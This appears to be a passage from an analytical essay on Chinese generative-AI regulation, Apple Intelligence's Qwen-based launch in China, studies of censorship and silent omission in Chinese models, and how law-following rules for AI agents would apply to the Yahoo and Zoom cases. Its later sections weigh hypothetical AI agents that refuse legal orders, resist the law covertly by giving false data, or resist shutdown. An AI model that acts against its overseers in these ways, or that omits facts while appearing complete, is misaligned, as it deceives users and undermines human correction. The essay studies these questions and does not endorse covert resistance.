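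Much of this repeats the 2000 decree on internet services, but Article 9 makes a chatbot's provider responsible as the producer of the text the chatbot writes, whereas Google.cn linked to pages that other people had written. When a provider finds illegal output, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the model (by retraining it, for example) and report it. Under Article 17, if a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must get a security assessment and file details of the algorithm. According to Techlicious, any generative AI product must be registered to operate in China.

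A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, explains how to do the assessment. It has applied since 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from 2024. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to prepare for registration. It lists 31 risks in five groups, and a safety team in California would test for many of the same risks. The first group contains eight kinds of political and other forbidden content. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine.

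The company has to build a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and three sets of test questions.

| Questions | Minimum in the set | Minimum tested | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

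The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore has to train the model to give answers that officials would accept, because a model that refuses everything connected with Chinese politics can't pass.

The standard also applies to training data. If more than 5% of the material sampled from a source is illegal or harmful, the company should not use any of that source. A model might then have little information about a subject because its developer left out whole websites, even if nobody trained it to avoid the subject.

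Companies write the keywords and questions themselves, so they still have to guess much of what officials want, as Google did when it compiled its blocked list. But officials can now examine the result before launch, and the Financial Times reported in 2024 that they also ask the models their own questions.

### Apple's two approvals

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in its phones in China. The launch then took almost two years. In March 2026 some owners of mainland iPhones could switch on Apple Intelligence, but the feature soon disappeared, and those who had already downloaded the model lost access to it. Apple blamed a software glitch and said the launch depended on regulatory approval, according to City News Service.

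The first approval came in July, when the Cyberspace Administration registered Apple's service. Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026), quoting the South China Morning Post, says the regulator approved six other smartphone AI services at the same time, including Samsung's and Huawei's.

In August, three people told Reuters that Apple had trained its own language model specifically for China, with Alibaba's support. Apple had been expected to rely on Chinese companies' models. It would be the first foreign company approved to offer its own model there, according to the Reuters story in Gulf Times, *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026). Techlicious had explained the partnership with Alibaba by saying that China accepted only models built by locally licensed companies. If Reuters is right, the rule is less strict than that,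 although Apple still needed a Chinese company's help with the training.

The second approval concerned the phones. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which issues the network access permits that phones need in China, had to allow iPhones to carry Alibaba's models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). The models were Qwen, which handles text and images, and Tongyi Wanxiang, which generates images. News of the permits came out in mid-October, but TechNode's *Apple reportedly plans December China launch for Apple Intelligence using Alibaba models* (2026) dates them to 29 September.

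On 31 October Apple announced that developers could test the features from 4 November and that everyone else would get them in December with iOS 27.3, an update to the iPhone's operating system. On 8 December Apple gave testers a release candidate, which becomes the final version if no serious problem appears. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 expected the public release the following week (*苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁*, 2026). Macs, iPads and the Vision Pro headset need further approvals. The release also leaves out Siri AI, the rebuilt voice assistant Apple announced in June 2026.

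Apple had strong reasons to accept these conditions. Gulf Times reports that it had lost ground in China to rivals such as Huawei, whose phones already had AI features, and that the lack of these features on iPhones may have hurt sales. Each month without approval made iPhones less attractive, so the authorities could put pressure on Apple without blocking anything.

### Apple's checks on other companies' AI apps

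In November 2026 Apple also began collecting proof that other developers had followed the AI rules. It added a page to App Store Connect, the website where developers submit their apps, for apps in the mainland store that offer AI-generated content or have features that need a security assessment. The page covers chatbots, image and video generators, and tools that alter voices or faces. Developers must provide the information when they submit a new app, and by 31 January 2027 for existing apps, according to TechNode.

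Developers who use another company's model may also have to upload an agreement showing they have permission. This makes it harder to sell an app in China that passes questions to an unregistered foreign model. In the summer of 2023, shortly before the measures took effect, Apple removed from its Chinese store more than 100 apps that offered services like ChatGPT.

### Which requests go to Qwen

According to *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (Constantin, 2026), most of the features run on Apple's own models. Qwen appears in Siri, the writing tools, and Visual Intelligence, which identifies things through the camera. The table also draws on *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* ("Testing AI on the Chinese iPhone", 2026), a test of the first developer version by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

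| Request | Who handles it |
|---|---|
| Remove an object from a photo, translate a conversation | Apple's model, on the phone |
| Rewrite, proofread or summarise text | Apple's model |
| Change a setting or ask Siri something simple | Apple |
| Ask Siri something harder, or ask about a document | Qwen, with permission |
| Write new text from a prompt ("Compose with Qwen") | Qwen |
| Ask about an object in front of the camera | Qwen |
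| Search for similar pictures | Baidu by default, or another installed app |

The boundaries are approximate. 极果's *国行Apple智能来了！能用哪些功能，哪些手机可升级，一文看懂* (2026), a Chinese consumer guide published before the test, noted that Apple had not explained exactly which steps used which model or where it processed the data. It added that Apple Intelligence and Alibaba's models had separate filing numbers, so the regulator had apparently approved them as separate systems.

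Users can decide whether to turn Qwen on. Apple said it would ask for permission before sending Qwen a question, document or image, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). When 爱范儿 asked Siri to plan a four-day trip to Jiuzhaigou, a nature reserve in Sichuan, Siri asked whether it could use Qwen and told the user to log in. The answer took seven or eight seconds. If the user said no, Siri did not complete the request.

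This is a better form of consent than TOM-Skype offered, but the prompt asks about sharing data and does not let users choose between filtered and unfiltered answers. Users must also sign in with a Qwen account or Apple's sign-in service, whereas ChatGPT through Siri required no account when Apple introduced it in 2024. Signing in could help Alibaba connect a question with a person.

Alibaba said that it would not train its models on these requests and responses. The promise is useful, but Alibaba could still keep requests for other purposes. The 2023 measures require providers to protect what users type, but the Cybersecurity Law requires companies to assist the police. Someone who shows Qwen a contract or a private letter gives Alibaba a copy that the police could demand.

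### What is known about the filters

Little public evidence shows how Apple's own Chinese model handles political subjects. Apple registered the model under the same rules as Chinese chatbots, so it presumably has to avoid the same content, but Apple has not published its keyword list or test questions. The trial by 爱范儿 included a holiday plan, a skincare product and a message to a late colleague, tasks that would not have shown political filtering.

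Two reports describe a filter on the phone itself. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* relays a Bloomberg report from early 2025 that Alibaba would censor and filter the output, but only on devices bought in China. Apple may have changed this plan when it trained its own model. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) states, without giving a source, that mainland phones download a "local security mechanism for content filtering" and keep the Chinese version even when their owners travel.

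If that is correct, the filter would also apply outside China. A student who bought an iPhone in Shanghai and moved to Toronto would keep using the Chinese assistant. A determined user can get around Apple's app store restrictions by opening an account in another country, but this restriction would last as long as the phone.

MacDailyNews also said that requests needing more computing power would go to servers in China instead of Private Cloud Compute, the system Apple designed so that even its own staff could not read users' requests. Apple's announcement, as reported in the press, did not confirm this. The servers' location matters for the same reason it did with iCloud.

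Outsiders should be able to learn more once the update ships. Researchers may be able to extract a filter stored on the phone, much as Knockel and colleagues reverse-engineered TOM-Skype. Qwen's filtering on Alibaba's servers will be harder to examine, because researchers can see only its answers.

### How often Chinese models refuse or leave things out

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) compares how four Chinese models and five built on American models responded to 145 questions about Chinese politics. The subjects came from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the authorities had blocked individually. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, compared with under 3% for OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama.

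The Chinese models that answered also gave shorter and less accurate replies. They denied the premise of a question, left out important facts or made things up. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

The study cannot fully separate deliberate filtering from the effects of training on an already censored internet. But the Chinese models also censored more than the others in English, for which uncensored training material is plentiful. Any single answer could also be an ordinary mistake, but such mistakes would not explain why the Chinese models refused so much more often.

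Another method is to compare a model's written reasoning with its final answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, did this with DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, using 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was missing or reworded in the final answer. The omitted material included references to government accountability and to people organising together. The written reasoning may not be a complete record of how the model reached its answer, but it does show that the model could produce the missing information.

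Neither study tested Qwen or Apple's Chinese model. Leonard Lin tested an earlier model, Qwen 2, in 2024 and found that it refused far more of his sensitive questions in English than in Chinese. The Chinese answers were often closer to the government's position, so fewer refusals did not mean that users learned more. Qwen has changed a great deal since then. Results from the current Qwen app might not apply to Siri either, since 爱范儿 found that Siri's travel plan was much less detailed than what Qwen's own app would provide. Apple's and Alibaba's settings for the iPhone could also affect political answers.

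### When an omission leaves no gap

Google.cn told users when it had removed results, and even without such a notice, people can compare one search engine's results with another's. An AI assistant writes one continuous answer instead of a list. If asked what happened in Beijing in 1989, it could write a fluent paragraph about economic reform and inflation without mentioning the killings. Every sentence might be true, and a reader who didn't already know about the killings would have no reason to suspect an omission.

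The standard may encourage models to answer selectively. Users can infer from a refusal that a subject is sensitive, but a model that refuses too many questions fails the test. A developer can reduce refusals by training the model to answer more openly or more selectively, and on political subjects only selective answers are safe for the company.

It is also harder for a company to disclose what is missing from a chatbot's answers. Google's program could add a notice whenever it removed a page, and a keyword filter on a chatbot could do the same. But if a developer has kept a subject out of the training data, or trained the model to avoid it, there may be no removal step to trigger a notice. The company could still put a general warning on every answer, although people would probably soon ignore it.

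Summaries and translations of a user's own messages could leave things out without the user noticing. For example, a relative abroad might send a long email that mentions a protest, and the summary might omit it. The full email is still on the phone, but someone who reads only the summary misses the protest, while the relative assumes they have read about it. No published test has found Apple's features doing this. Bing Translate removed more text when it deleted entire translations, but the empty box made the problem obvious.

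One advantage of an assistant over a page of search results is that users can question it. They can ask about a date or name that the first answer left out, or repeat the question in another language. Someone who already suspects an omission may learn more this way. Chen and Yang's experiment in Beijing suggests that most people would not try, because most participants did not look for foreign news even when they could read it freely.

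### Why OpenAI and Anthropic stay out

Gulf Times notes that neither ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, nor Claude, from its rival Anthropic, is available in mainland China. The Great Firewall blocks ChatGPT, but the companies also exclude China themselves. OpenAI said in early 2023 that conditions in some countries made it difficult or impossible to offer its tools in a way that fit its mission. It did not say whether those conditions were censorship, security or something else. In July 2024 it began blocking software developers in China who had been connecting to its models anyway.

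In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries such as China. It said the law could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use its models to help foreign militaries or build competing AI systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that cutting off companies linked to the Communist Party had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue.

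These reasons mainly concern what the Chinese state or a competitor could do with an American model. They do not address Google's argument that people in China would be better off with a censored foreign service. Most people there who want a chatbot will use Qwen, DeepSeek or another registered model, and staying out gives them nothing better. But by staying out, neither company has to store Chinese users' conversations where the police can demand them, or train a model to pass the political test.

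If either company entered China, it would also have to keep the Chinese model away from its other users. Apple reportedly trained a separate model for the mainland. A developer that used one model everywhere could spread the omissions it made for China to the rest of the world, as Microsoft did when Bing stopped showing pictures of tank man in the United States.

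## What AI developers' rules on obeying the law would do in these cases

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models out of mainland China, but they must still decide how those models should treat the law everywhere else. The decision matters more when a model works as an agent, because a company could give it work that Yahoo's lawyers and Zoom's staff did, such as answering police requests and closing accounts. Legal scholars have proposed rules for such agents, and OpenAI has published its own. The Yahoo and Zoom cases are a good test of these rules because they are well documented.

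### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI*, by four legal scholars (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues), argues that an AI agent should be loyal to the person or organisation it works for, but only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. The paper contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its owner too much.

To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights. They favor this most strongly for government work, where an agent might have to pass a test of law-following before officials could use it. They leave open which laws an agent should follow, but they care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs). They would let an agent take some actions that might turn out to be illegal.

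*Law-Following AI* (2025) argues for relying on law over the developer's own values. It says that law in a republic has "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values" because elected representatives have to agree on it, and independent courts interpret it and protect basic rights.

This argument does not apply to a country without those institutions, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that it does. One of the thirteen research questions at the end of their article is how to stop authoritarian governments from using law-following agents for repression. Such agents could block acts of resistance or report dissidents. They write that in an autocracy these agents may promote "rule by law", in which the government uses the law to control people without being subject to it.

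One of their enforcement ideas has a similar weakness. They suggest that AI chips might block agents that lack a law-following certificate, and compare this to the iPhone's hardware, which lets Apple control which apps an owner can install. Chinese officials used that control to keep VPN apps off iPhones.

### Laws that an AI system should reject

Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about more ordinary injustice, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it through elections.

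The state secrets law used against Shi Tao falls between these. Every country protects some secrets, and the law did not order anyone to imprison journalists. The injustice came from how officials used the law, so an agent that rejected only flagrantly wicked laws would have accepted the order about Shi.

For such cases, Kolt and colleagues raise the possibility of aligning AI systems with international human rights law, even where national law violates it. They present this as one possible response and don't firmly recommend it.

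### OpenAI's rule on applicable laws

A model specification is a developer's published document on how its AI models should behave. The first draft of OpenAI's specification, described in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the rule "Comply with applicable laws", which also barred the model from promoting or facilitating illegal activity.

A later version of the Model Spec placed the rule about obeying the law at the top level of OpenAI's "chain of command". The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the levels from highest to lowest as OpenAI's platform rules, the developer building on the model, the user, default guidelines and "untrusted text", such as a document the model reads during a task. A developer or user therefore could not override the rule about the law.

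OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the document is now organised around five values. Obeying the law is not one of them, but it remains important at the top level. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI's stated purpose for the top level now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws" and less on physical harm. He thinks this is a change for the worse.

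These two concerns can conflict. Yahoo's Beijing office could comply with the order about Shi only by exposing private personal information.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also lists maintaining the company's "license to operate" as a goal, which means protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. For most companies the phrase is figurative, but in China the licence is a document that officials can revoke. If OpenAI ever operated there, this goal would give it a strong reason to comply with officials' demands. However, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the goals are not direct instructions to the model, which is supposed to follow the chain of command.

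Kolt and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but that the revised version does not incorporate such legal texts. Mowshowitz says the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI relies more on rules. A model trained on the constitution would presumably use more of its own judgement on a request like the one about Shi, which makes the result harder to predict.

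Outsiders also can't easily tell how any of these companies adapts its models to national laws. Kolt and colleagues say that detailed information about the role of law in the design of widely used systems is not public. They want developers to disclose their decisions about that role, including which country's law a system should follow.

### An agent answers the request about Shi Tao

Suppose an AI agent had been handling official requests for Yahoo China in April 2004 and could retrieve data from users' accounts. In its order, the Beijing State Security Bureau cited state secrets and asked for the records and emails of one account.

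Under a plain local-law rule, the agent would have checked that the order was valid and supplied the data, as Yahoo China did.

A law-following agent would probably have supplied the data too. O'Keefe and colleagues designed their rule to stop owners from using agents to break the law, but Yahoo had not asked for anything illegal, and the harmful order came from the state. The rule could even have harmed Shi. If a manager in California had noticed the danger and told the agent to withhold the data, the agent might have had to refuse because withholding it was illegal.

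Whether the agent could obey the manager would depend on which laws it had to follow. Refusing the order may or may not have been a crime, so an agent that had to follow only the core of the criminal law, and could take some legal risks, might have been free to obey.

If the agent had followed Hong Kong law because a Hong Kong company owned the service, it could have refused the bureau but would not have had to. Shi complained in Hong Kong about the disclosure and lost, so an agent that refused only illegal actions would have had no reason to withhold the data.

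O'Keefe and colleagues also consider having an agent follow its prediction of what a court would decide, leaving out improper influences such as a judge's willingness to take bribes. In Shi's case, an accurate prediction would have favoured the bureau, since the court convicted him and he lost his appeal. Perhaps the agent should also ignore the Communist Party's influence over judges, but China has no courts free of that influence, so the agent would be predicting the decisions of a hypothetical court.

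Under OpenAI's chain of command, the bureau's letter would count as untrusted text with no authority of its own, because the bureau is not OpenAI, the business using the model, or the model's user. But if Chinese law applied, the rule about applicable laws would give the same letter force at the top level. Concern for private information would still count against disclosure. This would be a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's specification have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult ones.

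A legitimacy test is more promising. Both groups of scholars think law deserves deference partly because accountable institutions make it and independent courts interpret it. The order about Shi met neither condition. The Communist Party controls China's legislature and courts, and nothing in the order suggested that a judge had approved it.

However, an agent that judged whole legal systems this way would make serious mistakes. It would withhold even a kidnapper's log-in records from Chinese police. It might also trust democracies too much. The US Attorney General had no court order when she demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock. The agent would do better to examine each demand separately, asking who approved it, whether anyone could challenge it and what the alleged offence was.

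A human-rights test does take the offence into account. Under international human rights law, a government can restrict speech to protect national security, but only through a clear law and only as far as necessary. The agent could not judge this from the order, which did not describe the secrets or identify who had allegedly received them.

Yahoo's files included the same bureau's notices from Wang Xiaoning's subversion case. Kolt and colleagues mention research on AI systems that draw on collections of earlier decisions. An agent that drew on Yahoo's files in this way could have recognised the risk that this was another political case, and either refused or asked a lawyer outside China to decide.

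The agent could also have opened the message of 20 April and seen that the supposed secret was a set of instructions to journalists. But an agent that reads private email to decide whether to protect the account holder could also read it for the police. Once officials learned that Yahoo had a system able to read and assess every account, they could demand that Yahoo use it to look for dissidents. It would be safer for the agent to judge orders by the agency issuing them, the charge and earlier cases, even though it would make more mistakes.

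Refusal might not have protected Shi for long, because the data was on servers in mainland China. The bureau could have ordered Yahoo's employees to switch the agent off and retrieve the records themselves. OpenAI would not want the agent to resist. Its 2026 revision requires models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, according to Mowshowitz. That is a sensible safety rule, but it means that an agent's refusal protects a user only if the people who can overrule the agent are also in a position to refuse.

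### Whose law applied to the Zoom meetings

Shi Tao's case mainly concerned Chinese law, but the Tiananmen commemorations on Zoom involved several countries. Kolt and colleagues suggest several ways to choose which law applies in such a case. They note that someone also has to decide who makes that choice, which could be legislators, courts, developers or users.

The table shows how four of these tests apply to a meeting on US servers, with a host in New York and a participant in Shanghai. This assumes that the commemoration was illegal in China, as Chinese officials maintained.

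| The agent follows the law of the place where... | Law that applies | Host in New York | Participant in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| the server is | US | Keeps the account | Stays in the meeting |
| the developer is | US | Keeps the account | Stays in the meeting |
| the user is | US for the host, Chinese for the participant | Keeps the account | Has to leave the meeting |
| the affected people are | Possibly both | Unclear | Unclear |

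The first three tests protect the host, so they give Zoom no reason to close American accounts. They disagree about the participant in Shanghai.

A server's location is fairly easy to establish, but a company can change where it stores data, as Apple did with its Chinese users' iCloud data. If an agent followed the law of the server's location, such a change would alter the law it applied to people who had not moved.

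Applying the law of the place where the developer is based would have excluded Chinese law from Zoom's meetings, because Zoom is based in California. But the same test would apply Chinese law to a meeting in New York if the agent ran on Alibaba's Qwen. Kolt and colleagues also list the law of the deployer, the organisation that runs the service. Apple's arrangement with Guizhou-Cloud Big Data shows how a company can choose a deployer partly because of the law that the deployer is subject to.

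Applying the law of the user's location is closest to Zoom's terms of service and the policy it adopted after the scandal. The agent would need to know where everyone was. Kolt and colleagues suggest using live location data and account information, and want developers to test how accurately their systems identify the right jurisdiction. Greater accuracy would harm some people in China. Someone in Shanghai can use a VPN to appear to be in another country and get past a simple check, but a more accurate check would remove them from the meeting.

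A meeting can affect people who never attended, such as the parents whom Chinese police contacted. Chinese officials could argue that a commemoration affects everyone in China who might hear about it, so Chinese law should apply to the whole meeting. But if the test is meant to protect the people affected, it gives the agent a reason to keep the participants' names from the police.

What these rules would require of an AI can change quickly when the law changes, as it did in Hong Kong in 2020. Zoom suspended the account of a host there in May, and on 30 June the Chinese government imposed a national security law on the city. Kolt and colleagues see automatic updating as an advantage of legal alignment, because its standards change whenever legislatures change the law. In Hong Kong, this could have applied the new restrictions to every conversation with an agent almost immediately.

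None of these tests would have caught the complaints that Xinjiang Jin and others allegedly invented, because the complaints were about terrorism and child abuse, which are also crimes in the United States. OpenAI's 2026 revision lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk, according to Mowshowitz. An agent could have handled the complaints better than Zoom's staff did by noticing the repeated wording and checking the claims against the meeting. But an agent that believed the complaints could have closed the meeting within seconds.

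### How an AI agent differs from a company's employees

Chinese police cannot arrest an AI agent or threaten its family, but this removes Yahoo's best reason for complying only if the company has no employees in China whom the police could punish instead.

The authorities can also screen AI models before they are put to work, which they could not do with Yahoo's lawyers. They already require chatbots to pass a political test before launch. If they tested agents for obedience in the same way, they could keep any that refused political orders from ever handling a case.

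An agent's speed would have made little difference to Shi, since Yahoo complied almost at once. Scale matters more, because an agent could easily write and update the precise filtering rules that take people a lot of work. That work may be why Bing relied on one crude rule for Xi Jinping's name. More precise rules might help people whose harmless searches a crude filter blocks, but they would make it harder to discuss Xi using nicknames and puns.

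Kolt and colleagues argue more generally that perfect compliance can be harmful even when a law is reasonable, because legislators usually expect the authorities to enforce it only some of the time. In China, ordinary delays and mistakes may protect people from unreasonable laws.

If many AI agents follow the same interpretation of a law, changing that interpretation changes how all of them behave. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one American judge could have this effect on every law-following agent, and suggest assigning such cases to panels of randomly chosen judges. A Chinese regulator could have the same effect by issuing a notice.

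Employees can also leak information or resign, as Google's staff did over Project Dragonfly. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and that some of them may refuse, but obedient AI agents would not.

However, human resistance is not very reliable. A Zoom employee in the United States objected to Jin's requests on free speech grounds but later sent him user data. Most of Google's staff could not object to Dragonfly because they did not know it existed.

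A developer could build some of these safeguards into an agent. Under OpenAI's revised specification, the model should report disagreements with decisions and signs that human oversight has been compromised. Whether this helps depends on who receives the report, and at Zoom that might have been Jin. Sending reports to a lawyer in another country would be safer. The agent could also insist on written orders and keep copies, which state security officers reportedly refused to give Jin.

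According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 revision also bars models from getting around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task. Apple did something close to this when it left Guizhou-Cloud Big Data to answer Chinese police requests for iCloud data. Under OpenAI's rule, an AI agent should not arrange for another company's agent to answer such requests.

### The case against letting AI systems choose which laws to follow

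An AI system that rejects some laws needs a standard for doing so, and its developer would usually provide one. O'Keefe and colleagues think this gives too much power to a small and unrepresentative group. They cite the reaction to Google's Gemini image generator in 2024, when critics accused the company of imposing its employees' politics after Gemini portrayed German soldiers from 1943 as racially diverse. People disagree about both law and ethics, but courts can settle legal disputes, and there is no equivalent for ethical ones.

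Kolt and colleagues warn that if AI systems chose which laws to obey, the law could become less clear and apply less equally, which might eventually erode the rule of law. But they also say that AI systems should reject laws supporting genocide, so they evidently think the risk is worth taking in extreme cases.

A Chinese official could object more strongly that a California company that decides which countries have legitimate laws has power over people who cannot vote it out or appeal its decisions. The company may also misjudge a case, because an order that mentions state secrets might concern a real spy. Commercial interests could influence its judgement too. Anthropic excludes Chinese-owned companies partly because they might use its models to develop competing ones.

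OpenAI is also wary of giving a model this kind of discretion. In explaining its approach, it wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The 2026 revision, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose".

These objections are strongest against an AI system that resists the law secretly, for example by giving the police false data, rather than one that refuses openly and passes the order to a person who can overrule the system. Kolt and colleagues also point out that civil disobedience can be morally right, and O'Keefe and colleagues think legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

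A rule of obeying local law also depends on the developer's judgement. Chinese and American law conflicted over the Zoom meetings, so someone had to choose between them. Human rights law would at least give the developer a standard it had not written itself, although the developer would still have to interpret that standard. The developer could limit its own discretion further by announcing in advance which demands its models would refuse. Governments would then know what they were allowing into the country, and some would not allow it.
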